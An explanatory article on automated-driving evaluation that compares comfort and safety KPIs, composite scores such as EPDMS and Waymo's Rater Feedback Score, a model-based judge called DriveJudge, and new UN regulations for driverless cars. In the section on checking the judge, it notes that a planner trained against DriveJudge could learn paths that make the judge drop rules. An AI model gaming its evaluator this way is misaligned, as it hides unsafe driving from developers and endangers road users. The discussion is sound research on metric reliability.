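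Caution can also cause the hard braking that comfort KPIs penalise. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), users in China complained that the cars kept yielding and then braked hard when other drivers cut in. A developer who saw only the poor deceleration score might soften the braking, when it would be better to change how the car responds to drivers who cut in.

None of this shows how much a given peak acceleration lowers a rating, because Wang and colleagues did not match their riders' answers to measurements from the car. JD Power's *U.S. Robotaxi Experience Study*, a 2026 survey in six American cities, covers trust, perceived safety and future use, and its description mentions no driving data. Operators are in the best position to link passengers' ratings to driving data. Motional's *DriverlessEd Chapter 3* (2022) describes how staff note uncomfortable moments on test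 rides and engineers then look up those moments in the car's log. The company gives no results, and its staff may not be typical passengers.

### Can one reference value suit everyone?

Riders differ too much for any reference value to mean "good" to all of them. In the model by Peng and colleagues, the mean comfort rating is 2.1 when every metric is at its average. If riders' average ratings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.2, roughly 4 per cent of riders would rate that drive below zero, on the uncomfortable side of the scale. If peak lateral acceleration rises by two standard deviations and nothing else changes, the mean falls to 0.24. The mean is still positive, so an engineer who looked only at it would call both drives acceptable, but roughly 42 per cent of riders would be uncomfortable on the second.

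One answer is to offer several reference values, such as Rothenhäusler's three driver profiles, and let passengers choose between them. The normal and aggressive profiles also allow harder braking than acceleration, on the grounds that people tolerate it better. The simulator study found slightly less tolerance for backward than for forward motion, although six of the 23 participants had the opposite preference. Separate profiles help with differences in taste, but someone still has to determine the limits for each one.

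Engineers can also reply that a KPI only has to screen out rides that nearly everyone would dislike, not predict anyone's exact rating. This is a good reply to the low R². Suppose that 10 rides in 100 are dreadful because the car corners far too fast, and that ratings of the other 90 vary with mood, scenery and traffic. Lateral acceleration may then explain little of the variance and still identify all 10 bad rides. Discomfort also rose with acceleration for 22 of 23 people, which supports the reply because people who disagree about the limit can still agree about which of two jolts is worse.

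But a screen needs the right threshold, and the experiments support different ones. With a braking reference of 3.5 m/s², a car can brake far harder than the simulator participants accepted and still pass. With a reference of 1.13 m/s², the end of their "so-so" band, the stronger chauffeur-like braking would score 0.75 and fail, although riders on the test track gave it more than 6 out of 7. An acceleration screen would also let through the baffling lane change and the brisk stop in front of a pedestrian, whatever its threshold.

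To judge a screen, researchers would have to count how many disliked rides and how many well-liked rides score below 1. They would need rides on both sides of the threshold, including braking between 1.5 and 3.5 m/s² that passengers can anticipate. Part of what they need already exists in the repeatable braking test that Guo, Kedia and colleagues describe in *Experimental Setup for the Comfort Evaluation in Automated Vehicle*. The test varies the starting speed and stopping distance and records acceleration, jerk and duration. Stopping from 10 m/s requires average braking of 1 m/s² over 50 m and 3.3 m/s² over 15 m, and passengers could rate that whole range in an afternoon.

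## Do the scores match human judgements of driving quality?

Several research groups have tested composite scores like EPDMS against the judgements of people who watched a recording or saw a planned path drawn over a camera image. These viewers can't feel jolts as a passenger would, but they can judge whether the driving made sense in that situation, while a passenger looking at a phone may not notice the car cutting a corner. Many of the disagreements found between the scores and the viewers concern moments when a good driver would leave the lane centre, slow down or wait.

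### Four ways to test a metric

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, list four ways to test a driving metric:

1. People choose the better of two paths for the same scene. The metric should give the chosen path the higher score.
2. People label single drives as reasonable or unreasonable. The metric should score the reasonable ones higher.
3. Researchers run planners in closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions change what happens next. Planners that score well on the metric should also do well there.
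4. Developers use the metric to select or train a driving function. The function should then drive better on the road.

Road tests give the most direct evidence, but they are expensive. Cao and colleagues instead compared EPDMS with closed-loop simulation, and they do not claim that it predicts performance on real roads. Across 83 planners, EPDMS explained 80 per cent of the variance in closed-loop scores. They had to leave out lane keeping, traffic lights and extended comfort because the simulator does not support them in closed-loop tests. The result therefore provides no evidence for lane keeping, one of the two KPIs that human judges dispute most.

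Closed-loop scores also follow fixed rules, so two metrics can agree because both omit the same aspect of driving. Among the eight planners that Wang and colleagues compared, ego progress was the subscore that best predicted the Bench2Drive driving score, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The correlation for collision avoidance was only 0.45, partly because all eight planners rarely collide. These results suggest that a car should keep making progress, but human judges are much less sure.

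### Expert drivers do not get full marks

Song and colleagues, who created the DriveCritic dataset and model in October 2025, found that the trained drivers in NAVSIM's recordings average 0.92 on EPDMS in the training scenes and 0.90 in the test scenes. One would expect trained drivers to score closer to 1. They almost never collide or leave the road. In the test scenes they lose the most on ego progress and lane keeping, scoring 0.87 on each.

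These totals leave out the benchmark's human filter, which ignores any check that the recorded driver also failed. Judging by the subscores, the test average would be about 0.96 with the filter, and only ego progress would still lower the drivers' scores.

A low score for a trained driver can be correct, since trained drivers sometimes drift or drive too slowly. But when Song and colleagues looked at the low-scoring scenes, they found that the drivers often had a good reason for driving as they did, such as making room for an obstacle.

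### Passing a stopped van

Suppose a van stopped at the kerb blocks part of the lane. Car A moves 0.9 m to the left of the lane centre for three seconds, passes the van and covers 95 per cent of the reference distance. Car B stays at the lane centre, slows behind the van and covers 60 per cent. Both cars pass every other check.

A car fails the lane-keeping check if it is more than 0.5 m from the lane centre for more than two seconds, so car A scores 0 on it. With the EPDMS weights, car A's total is (4.75 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2)/16 = 0.86, which is lower than the (3 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2)/16 = 0.88 of car B, which waits behind the van. Failing the lane-keeping check lowers the total as much as losing 0.4 of ego progress, so passing the van this way raises the total only if the car gains more ego progress than that. If car A had moved over for 1.9 seconds instead of three, it would have passed the check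 and scored 0.98.

The human filter removes car A's penalty only if the recorded driver also moved over to pass the van. It also does little to stop planners losing points for sensible caution, because it applies only when the human scored 0. A driver who slows down for a pedestrian near the kerb might get 0.6 for progress, so a planner that does the same still loses points.

### Which path people preferred

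Song and colleagues collected 1,166 pairs of paths to test EPDMS on such cases. Each pair contains the recorded driver's path and one from a fixed library of possible paths. One author labelled the whole test set and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge.

In 663 pairs, one path keeps to the lane and the other makes more progress. The annotator preferred the human path in 91.7 per cent of these pairs. They include cases in which the human stayed in lane and the alternative did not, so a preference for leaving the lane cannot explain this result by itself. The other 503 pairs differ only in progress, and the human path is always the slower one. The annotator preferred it in 60.4 per cent of these pairs, so neither "faster is better" nor "slower is better" would be a reliable rule.

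EPDMS agreed with the annotator in 41.4 per cent of all pairs, which is worse than chance, partly because of how the researchers chose the pairs. In the progress-only pairs, the alternative path covers more ground and is otherwise equal, so EPDMS always scores it higher. It therefore agreed with the annotator only in the 199 progress-only pairs (39.6 per cent) where the annotator also preferred the faster path. The overall figure implies that EPDMS agreed with the annotator in about 43 per cent of the lane-keeping pairs.

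The test therefore confirms that EPDMS can misjudge these situations, but it does not measure how often this happens in ordinary traffic. It also depends on one person's judgement. Song and colleagues did not measure whether a second annotator would agree, and they acknowledge that the labels may be biased. It would take many disagreements to change the conclusion for the lane-keeping pairs, where the preference was 91.7 per cent, but far fewer to change a conclusion based on a 60 to 40 split.

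### Sorting reasonable from unreasonable driving

Sun, Xie and colleagues collected more labels and asked a simpler question. They calculated rule scores for the human driving in a public collection of more than 300,000 20-second clips. They then picked out low-scoring segments and asked annotators whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances, which gave 33,577 labelled two-second windows. The annotators accepted most of the driving and judged 15.3 per cent of the windows to be failures, for example because the driver ran a red light or crept too close to pedestrians.

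The main measure of success is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen reasonable drive scores higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect metric has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose three reasonable drives score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and two unreasonable ones score 0.6 and 0.3. Pairing each reasonable drive with each unreasonable one gives six pairs. The reasonable drive scores higher in five of them, all except 0.5 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

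Unlike the percentage of correct labels, AUC needs no pass mark, and a metric can't get a good AUC by approving everything. Of the 1,083 windows in the test set, 76.7 per cent are reasonable, so a metric that approved every window would get that percentage of labels right. The language model GPT-5.4, without special training, got almost exactly the same percentage right with a pass mark of 0.7, but its AUC was 48.59 out of 100, no better than chance.

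EPDMS reached an AUC of 57.67 on this test set, so it ranked a reasonable drive above an unreasonable one only slightly more often than chance. With a pass mark of 0.9, it matched 44 per cent of the labels.

But the researchers chose these windows because human driving had scored low on the rules, and this selection can lower the AUC considerably. In the example with five drives, keeping only those that score below 0.7 leaves one reasonable drive at 0.5 and two unreasonable ones at 0.6 and 0.3. The AUC then falls from 0.83 to 0.5 for the same metric. EPDMS would probably do better on ordinary driving, which contains many reasonable drives with high scores. The figure of 57.67 measures how well it separates reasonable from unreasonable drives among those already selected for low scores on the rules.

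The drives in the test set also come from human drivers. People cut corners and run red lights, but a planner may fail in ways no human driver would, and these labels can't show whether EPDMS would catch such failures.

### Waymo's Rater Feedback Score

A different approach, used in Waymo's Rater Feedback Score (RFS), is to have people rate several paths in advance and then score a planner by how close it comes to a good one. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced RFS in *WOD-E2E*, with a dataset of 4,021 rare driving situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a scooter falling over in front of the car. They argue that NAVSIM's rules do not suit such situations, because time to collision is hard to calculate for a flock of birds and a car may have to leave the road to avoid an accident.

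For each scene, a rater selects three different paths from a set of computer-generated candidates and scores them. Each path starts with 10 points and loses two for each problem with safety, the law or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more if a path has several faults at once. At least one of the three paths must count as safe and feasible.

The planner's path is then compared with each rated path at three and five seconds:

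score = *s* × 0.1^max(0, *e* − 1),

where *s* is the rating and *e* is the planner's distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance. There are separate limits for sideways and forward distance, and the larger *e* counts. At 11 m/s or more, a path may be 1.0 m off to the side after three seconds and 1.8 m after five. The limits are tighter at lower speeds.

Suppose one of the three rated paths has a rating of 10, and a planner's path is 1.5 m to the side of it after three seconds and 1.7 m after five. The first distance exceeds the 1 m limit by half, so the score is 10 × 0.1^0.5 = 3.2. The second is within its limit and scores 10. If neither of the other rated paths gives a better result, the RFS is the average, 6.6. The final score cannot fall below 4, so a car that turns right when all three rated paths turn left still gets 4 out of 10. *SUV*, a planning study from August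 2026, still uses RFS and averages it over 11 types of scenario, so that each type counts equally.

Xu, Lin and colleagues tested RFS by changing a planner in ways that should help in rare situations. The score rose from 7.14 to 7.22 with training on the new dataset, to 7.30 with more cameras and to 7.39 when the planner combined several attempts. This is encouraging but indirect evidence that RFS matches human judgement, because nobody rated the changed planner's paths.

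Song and colleagues object that the ratings are expensive to collect and that nobody outside Waymo could tell what separates a 7 from an 8. Waymo's list of deductions, published the same month, resolves much of the second complaint, although raters still decide on the extra deductions. More seriously, RFS measures only how far a path is from a rated one. A path 0.9 m to the left of a perfect path gets the same 10 as one 0.9 m to the right, even if there is a cyclist on the left.

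Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, found such cases among 151 of Waymo's scenes. They asked people whether a planner's path added any threat compared with the recorded driver's path. In one scene where the planner's path had a perfect RFS, the driver gave way to a cyclist, but neither the planner's path nor the path rated 10 did. In another, the driver stayed still while the planner crept into a junction. Even in the highest of ten RFS bands, 40 per cent of the paths added a threat.

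The 40 per cent may include paths that were not dangerous, because the researchers' list of 32 threats includes poor-quality driving and they told annotators to flag any plausible future risk. For Poutine, one of the planners tested, 65 per cent of paths added some threat, but only 17 per cent added a collision threat. Three of the researchers agreed fairly well on the labels (79 per cent overlap), while two annotators from outside the project, who had less training, were less consistent.

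### Letting a model decide which KPIs apply

Fixed rules may fail because they ignore the situation, and a model that can interpret camera images might supply that context. DriveCritic uses such a model to choose the better of two paths. It agreed with the annotator in 76.0 per cent of the 1,166 pairs, far more often than EPDMS. But it changed its choice in 18.2 per cent of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the paths. Always choosing the human path would have matched the annotator in 912 pairs, or 78.2 per cent, though that rule can't be used to compare two planners.

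DriveJudge uses the model only to select which of seven rules are useful for judging a scene. Ordinary code then calculates the scores for those rules. In the example of the stopped van, the model should drop lane keeping. With the EPDMS weights, car A would then score 13.75/14 = 0.98 and car B 12/14 = 0.86, which is the order most people would choose. An engineer can also see which rules the model dropped, whereas a single score from a model is hard to check.

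On the 1,083 test windows, the eight-billion-parameter version of DriveJudge reached an AUC of 78.90 and the smaller version reached 77.95, compared with 57.67 for EPDMS. Both the human labels and the rules contributed to this result. Without training on the labels, the method reached only 56.13, so asking a model about context was not enough by itself. A trained model that scored the drives directly, without the rules, reached 68.67.

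### A benchmark with the cautious cases removed

Sun, Xie and colleagues also tested DriveJudge on the DriveCritic pairs, after removing 304 they considered ambiguous. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each method agreed with the annotator.

| Method | All 1,166 pairs | Remaining 862 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4 | 56.5 |
| Always choose the human path | 78.2 | 70.5 |
| DriveCritic | 76.0 | 76.3 |
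| DriveJudge (larger version) | not tested | 82.8 |

In the second row, choosing the human path was right in 912 pairs before the removal and in 608 afterwards, so the annotator must have preferred the human in all 304 removed pairs. 304 is also the number of progress-only pairs in which the annotator preferred the human, who was always the slower driver.

The likely explanation is that the researchers removed every progress-only pair in which the slower path was the correct answer. This fits their description of a typical ambiguous pair, in which one car creeps forward while the other stands still. It also fits the rise in the EPDMS result, because EPDMS had been wrong in every pair where the slower path was correct. If this explanation is right, the faster path is the correct answer in all the remaining progress-only pairs. DriveJudge's 82.8 per cent is still the best result on the reduced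 set, but it is not evidence that the model can identify when a car should hold back.

### Higher scores for the same planners

Sun, Xie and colleagues re-scored eight versions of existing planners on NAVSIM with DriveJudge, and every score rose. Scores ranged from 0.818 to 0.865 with EPDMS and from 0.882 to 0.924 with DriveJudge. The researchers take this as a sign that fixed rules undervalue modern planners. The evidence is weak, because dropping a rule that a car has broken raises its score whether or not breaking the rule was justified.

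Six of the eight planners kept their rank. The other two, which were neighbours in the ranking, swapped places and differed by only 0.001 under DriveJudge. A team that only wants to rank planners on these scenes would gain little from the model. It could be more useful to an engineer investigating why a particular drive scored badly.

### Who checks the judge?

An AUC of 78.90 still means that the model puts about one in five pairs of reasonable and unreasonable drives in the wrong order. How much a mistake changes the score depends on which indicator the model wrongly drops. Wrongly dropping lane keeping for a car that drifts for no reason can raise its score from 0.88 to 1. Driving direction is a gate, so wrongly dropping it can raise the score of a car on the wrong side of the road from 0 to 1.

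The model's instructions describe collision checks as always critical, but its training labels mark any rule, including a collision check, as irrelevant if a drive broke it and the annotators still found the driving reasonable. This makes sense when an error in the recorded data has produced a false collision, but a developer would want to know how often the model treats a real collision as irrelevant.

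Dropping rules also can't reveal a fault that no rule covers. Even when Sun, Xie and colleagues used the human labels to choose the rules, the scores matched only 93.8 per cent of those labels. A model that selects from seven rules will miss some of the 32 threats on the other group's list, however well it interprets the scene.

The researchers suggest using DriveJudge to train planners, which would make its mistakes more serious. The model uses the planned path to decide which rules apply, so a planner could learn to produce paths that cause DriveJudge to drop rules that would lower the planner's score. Developers would need new human labels for the trained planner's driving, because the existing labels cover only human drivers.

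A safer use is to keep the collision checks fixed, publish the score with and without the model's exemptions, and have people review the drives in which the model dropped a gate. Some developers already report scores with and without the simpler human filter. *WTR-Drive* (2026), for example, does this for EPDMS, so readers can see how much of a planner's score depends on excused violations.

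## Do the scores match what regulators require?

An approval authority has to decide whether a car may carry passengers through situations that nobody has recorded yet, which is harder than picking the better of two paths, as an annotator does. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a common basis for this decision in two closely related texts, Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) and UN Regulation 185. They apply to systems that do all of the driving. They require the manufacturer to argue that its car is safe enough, but they set no minimum score.

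### What a manufacturer has to show

The rules set two general tests, according to Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026). The ADF must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and it must not create unreasonable risk for its occupants or other road users. The manufacturer supports both claims with a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, contrasts this approach with a single performance metric for every vehicle.

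For the 50 m curve, a safety case might start with the claim that the car stays in its lane in every curve of at least that radius on its permitted roads. The evidence could be simulations of many such curves, track tests that confirm the simulator's results, and drives on real roads. The manufacturer then has to explain why this evidence is enough to support the claim. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists the same three kinds of testing and adds that the test environments, including virtual ones, must meet credibility criteria.

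The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. If a supplier changes the steering motor, for example, these procedures should ensure someone checks whether the claim about curves still holds. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer has to monitor them and report safety problems, and each car must carry a data recorder.

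In March 2026, the co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the UN forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The minutes are in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules.

Some requirements concern the driving itself. The draft of early 2026 required that the ADF's behaviour "shall not cause collisions" and that the ADF "shall comply with traffic rules". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's trade group, quoted both clauses in a letter and objected that the first is unachievable, since sensors get blocked and cars need distance to stop. The word "cause" narrows the first clause, because a stationary car that somebody else hits has not caused the collision. But neither clause lets good scores elsewhere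 offset a violation, so an ADF that averages 0.95 on its KPIs still breaks the first if it causes one collision.

### Numbers in the annexes and the guidance

The few numbers in the UN working papers mostly concern what a car records and what its maker reports. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a May 2026 proposal to add a deceleration of 4 m/s² to a table in the annexes and to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. The deceleration appears next to an entry on falling back to a "mitigated risk condition", roughly a safe stop, so it does not look like a limit for everyday braking. Crash reporting in the draft depended on whether anyone needed medical attention and whether a vehicle needed towing.

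A guidance document will help manufacturers and authorities interpret the rules. One proposal for it, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, adds a reading list on safety performance indicators. The list includes J3237, an SAE document on metrics for assessing how an ADF drives, but it doesn't require manufacturers to use these metrics and sets no pass mark. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum was to consider the guidance in November 2026 and might adopt it in March 2027.

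Regulators may later require specific indicators. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists topics for a second phase of work, including metrics that give early warning of crashes. Proposals from that phase are due by January 2029. For now, engineers who want to use KPIs have to choose them and justify their choice.

### Which human driver?

"Competent and careful" serves as a reference value but has no number attached. The proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats it as a general concept, and manufacturers have to explain how they determine and apply it. They may compare the ADF with a reference driver, derived for example from human driving data, assess whether the ADF behaves as a good driver should, or do both. The guidance does not presume that either approach is better.

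The choice of reference driver can decide the result. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car doing 50 km/h, and the ADF stops it in 30 m. One manufacturer uses a reference driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds, brakes at 7 m/s² and stops in 34.6 m. Another uses a driver who brakes equally hard but reacts in 1 second and stops in 27.7 m. The ADF's ratio score is 1.15 against the first driver and 0.92 against the second.

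Groups with different interests have complained about this. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wrote that the standard has no defined baseline and asked for metrics and acceptance criteria tied to scenarios. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) also asked for objective criteria, and it wanted independent experts to check the safety case. The Alliance, however, argued that outside review does not remove the subjectivity and that regulators should not prescribe a company's internal processes in such detail.

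The best argument for leaving the number out is that nobody yet knows the right one. The Alliance calls the measurement of human driving an active area of research. A fixed number would also encourage manufacturers to tune their cars to it, as developers already do with benchmark scores. Without one, however, two authorities can disagree about the same car, and a manufacturer can pick an easy reference driver unless someone objects.

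The law commissions in the United Kingdom faced the same question. The table of contents of their report, published by the Scottish Law Commission, lists three possible safety standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause a fault accident, and something safer than the average driver. Some of the people they consulted thought all three were too low. The first standard can be much stricter than the third, because the average includes people who drive drunk or while reading messages.

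### A cut-in with numbers

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, is an example of a numerical rule. It covers automated lane keeping on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The original text, in the copy at MarkLines, limits the system to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

One of its requirements concerns a slower car that cuts in from the next lane. The system must avoid a collision if, at the moment the other car intrudes into the lane,

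TTC > *v*_rel / (2 × 6) + 0.35,

where *v*_rel is the closing speed in metres per second and TTC is in seconds. The 6 is a deceleration in m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allow for the delay before the brakes take full effect. Losing a closing speed *v*_rel at 6 m/s² takes a distance of *v*_rel²/(2 × 6), and dividing that distance by the closing speed gives the first term.

If the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car at 40 km/h, the closing speed is 5.6 m/s and the threshold is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of about 4.5 m. The system therefore has to avoid hitting a car that cuts in 5 m ahead. If the car cuts in 4 m ahead, the system still has to brake, but a collision would not break this requirement. The requirement applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

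The regulation's guidance also describes a model of a competent and careful driver. This driver notices the danger once the car cutting in has moved 0.375 m sideways, then takes 0.4 seconds to assess it and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Deceleration reaches 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) 0.6 seconds later. At a closing speed of 5.6 m/s, the model driver needs a gap of about 10 m when the assessment begins to avoid a crash. The automated system is expected to avoid any cut-in crash that the model driver would avoid.

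An engineer can turn the cut-in formula into a score by dividing the TTC it gives by the shortest TTC at which the ADF still avoids a collision. If that shortest TTC is 0.6 seconds at that closing speed, the ADF scores 0.81/0.6 = 1.35. A score of 1 is the legal minimum, which is not true of any Aachen KPI for a Level 4 car, even those that use the lateral limits of UN Regulation 79. However, the formula covers one manoeuvre on one type of road, so passing it is necessary but far from sufficient for approval.

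### Three different dates for one set of rules

News reports disagree about when the new rules take effect, partly because the two texts belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the text on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. The regulation is expected to be adopted and enter into force on 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the 62 members (at least 13) object. That is unlikely after a unanimous vote.

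CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who also expected the rules to take effect in January 2027. UN News reported that they would take effect "roughly one month" after the June vote, which doesn't fit the six-month procedure.

GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, Canada and China. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, explains that the vote itself establishes a global regulation. GTR 26 has existed since the vote on 24 June 2026, but it does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. Each member that voted for it should start that process, but may conclude that it cannot adopt the text.

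### Europe, Britain, America and China

The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The version consolidated in March 2026 on EUR-Lex requires documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios. A 2026 amendment, also published there, adds specifications for automated valet parking. The 2022 version suggests an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation for comparable transport services, which is a numerical target for harm. The KPIs in this field do not measure harm. The European Transport Safety Council argued that such criteria should be based on recent accident data for the same area and service, and should require more safety than the present level.

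In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for a safety standard based on careful and competent human drivers. According to Gardner, the government had yet to write the secondary legislation as of July 2026. Gardner expected Britain to align its technical requirements with the UN rules.

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the law requires federal safety standards to be objective and measurable, so the "competent and careful" test is hard to adopt in the United States. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. The planned chapters include safety cases and behavioural competencies. NHTSA has also asked to renew its crash-reporting rules for three years, in a streamlined form that it describes as more focused on safety-critical information.

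China has gone furthest towards common tests. Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reported in June that the industry ministry had finished drafting a mandatory national standard and was seeking final approval. The standard covers the core of GTR 26 and adds standardised test scenarios and more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4. Fixed scenarios make cars easier to compare, but developers can tune their cars to them.

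### From good scores to an approvable car

Suppose a manufacturer submits results from the Aachen study's 1,460 road variations, with a score of at least 1 on every KPI in every run. These results would justify approval only if the roads covered the situations the car will meet, the simulator reproduced the real car's behaviour, there were enough runs to reveal rare failures, and a good score meant a low risk of harm.

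The scores first fall short in the range of situations they cover. A correction to the draft guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, refers to a description of how the manufacturer selects scenarios to cover the situations that the car can reasonably be expected to meet. The Aachen roads contain no other traffic, so results from them cannot support any claim about pedestrians, cyclists or cut-ins. Adding traffic would help, but the manufacturer would still need a reason to believe that the list of scenarios is complete. The manufacturer could take recordings from the streets where the car will operate and count the events that match no scenario on the list. If the count keeps rising as the recordings accumulate, the list is too short.

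Driving some of the same curves on a track tests the simulator's credibility more directly. Suppose the real car's peak lateral acceleration is consistently 15 per cent higher than the simulated one. A simulated peak of 2.7 m/s² scores 1.11 against the reference of 3 m/s², while the real car peaks at 3.1 m/s² and scores 0.97. The manufacturer could then require a simulated score of at least 1.15. This correction works only for the kind of curve it came from, and only for errors in the car's motion, not in its sensors.

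### The rule of three

Even a perfect simulator leaves the problem of rare events. The calculation behind the 275 million miles for American fatalities has a simple general form, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. If a car drives *n* kilometres without an event of some kind, such as a crash, the true rate of that event is, with 95 per cent confidence, no higher than about

3 / *n*.

This is called the rule of three, and it works for simulated runs as well as for kilometres. If all 1,460 runs ended without a crash, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/1,460, or one run in 490. If each run covers 200 m, the study totals 292 km, and the upper limit on the crash rate is one per 97 km. The human drivers in the independent study of Waymo's fleet had 4.06 crashes per million miles, or about one every 396,000 km.

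That comparison is unfair to scenario-based testing because the runs concentrate difficult moments that are rare in ordinary driving. If a car meets a curve like these once every 100 km, a limit of one failure in 490 curves becomes one failure in 49,000 km. That is much better, but it is still about eight times the human crash rate and covers only curves. The conversion also assumes that the tested curves are a random sample of those the car will meet, whereas the Aachen researchers used evenly spaced values.

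The true rate may be far below the limit, but an authority can't approve a car on that possibility. Confirming the EU's indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour in this way would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 15 hours a day, would need about five and a half years.

The rule no longer applies after the first event. The limit rises to about 4.7/*n* with one event and 6.3/*n* with two. A manufacturer that plans for the minimum distance and has one crash near the end therefore has to drive over 50% farther than planned to support the same claim.

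### Do near misses predict crashes?

Surrogate safety measures can compensate for the shortage of crashes if they are linked to crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of this link to the UN working group (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It used SHRP2, an American study that recorded everyday driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Time to collision distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.832, while the distance to the vehicle ahead did better, with 0.883.

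In about 83 out of 100 comparisons, a crash has a more dangerous TTC than a piece of normal driving. This is good evidence that TTC responds to danger, but weaker evidence that it predicts crashes. Cars about to collide are close together almost by definition, so a high AUC is hardly surprising if the values come from the last second or two before impact.

Crashes are also so rare that most flags are false alarms. Suppose one short segment of driving in 100,000 contains a crash, and a TTC threshold flags 80 per cent of the segments with a crash and 20 per cent of those without. In a million segments, it would flag eight of the ten crashes and about 200,000 segments of normal driving, so only about one flagged segment in 25,000 would contain a crash. An engineer who halves the number of flags may have changed only how closely the car follows others in slow traffic.

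The SHRP2 drivers were human, and an ADF can fail in ways that people don't. If its sensors miss a pedestrian, the car calculates no TTC for that pedestrian, and its log shows nothing unusual before the impact. Surrogate measures for an ADF therefore need an independent record of the scene, from a roadside camera or a second set of sensors, for at least a sample of drives.

A more relevant test would follow several fleets, or several versions of the software, and check whether those with more near misses per kilometre later have more injuries per kilometre. The Commission plans to extend its work to more datasets and to data from the field. Until someone runs such a test on automated cars, a good TTC score is evidence that the car kept its distance, but only indirect evidence that it will hurt fewer people.

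### Counting events in service

After approval, the manufacturer can count real events, but a count needs a measure of exposure, such as the distance driven. A fleet with 30 crashes in 10 million km has half the crash rate of one with 12 crashes in 2 million km. For this reason, Consumer Reports says the American crash reports should include the miles driven with the system engaged. It also wants companies to report whether the car was outside its permitted conditions and whether someone was assisting it remotely.

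Indicators of this kind are easier to interpret than a ratio with a limit from a cruise-control standard. An engineer can count how often per 1,000 km an automated vehicle brakes hard, runs a red light or has a TTC below one second, then divide that rate by the rate for human drivers in the same district. A result of 1 means the event is equally frequent for both. Both rates must come from similar sensors and the same processing, or the comparison will have the same fault as comparing jerk values that were smoothed differently.

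Distance alone is a crude measure of exposure. Suppose an ADF brakes hard ten times per 1,000 km in the city and twice per 1,000 km on the motorway. With 80 per cent of its driving in the city, the overall rate is 8.4. If the company moves most of its cars to airport runs and the city share falls to 20 per cent, the rate falls to 3.6, although the software is the same. A fair comparison needs separate rates for each type of road, and preferably for day and night too. Some events also need a denominator other than distance. Failures to give way, for example, are better measured per junction crossed than per kilometre.

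Rates based on small counts are also uncertain. Ten crashes in a million kilometres give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 18 crashes per million kilometres. If human drivers in the area have 15 per million, we cannot yet tell whether the ADF is better. After 100 crashes in ten million kilometres, the interval narrows to about 8 to 12 per million, and the ADF's advantage is clear. Hard braking is far more common than crashing, so its rate becomes precise within weeks, but even a precise rate of hard braking is not a measure of harm.

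### Driverless fleets and the average driver

The crash records of driverless fleets now provide the most direct evidence of safety. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. The independent study found a reduction of 68 per cent, but it also counted minor crashes, so the two figures don't conflict.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are too few to show much about deaths alone. Human drivers would have had about three fatalities over that distance at the average American rate, so even a perfect record would barely show an improvement. The number of deaths also depends on which crashes are counted. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stationary vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. This crash counts if an analyst includes every fatal crash that involved a Waymo, but not if they include only crashes that the ADF caused.

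Most of the dispute is about the human crash rate. Companies have to report minor contacts that human drivers would not report, and US government estimates suggest that police never hear of about 60 per cent of crashes with only property damage. Suppose a fleet has three such crashes per million miles and the police record two for human drivers. The fleet's rate then looks 50 per cent higher. But if the police recorded only 40 per cent of the human crashes, the true human rate is five, and the fleet's rate is 40 per cent lower. Serious crashes rarely go unrecorded, so comparisons of serious injuries are more reliable.

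Robotaxis spend much of their time on city streets, where people crash more often per mile than on motorways, so a benchmark based on the national average would set the human crash rate too low. Analysts can correct for this with local data, but human data for the same streets, hours and weather is harder to find.

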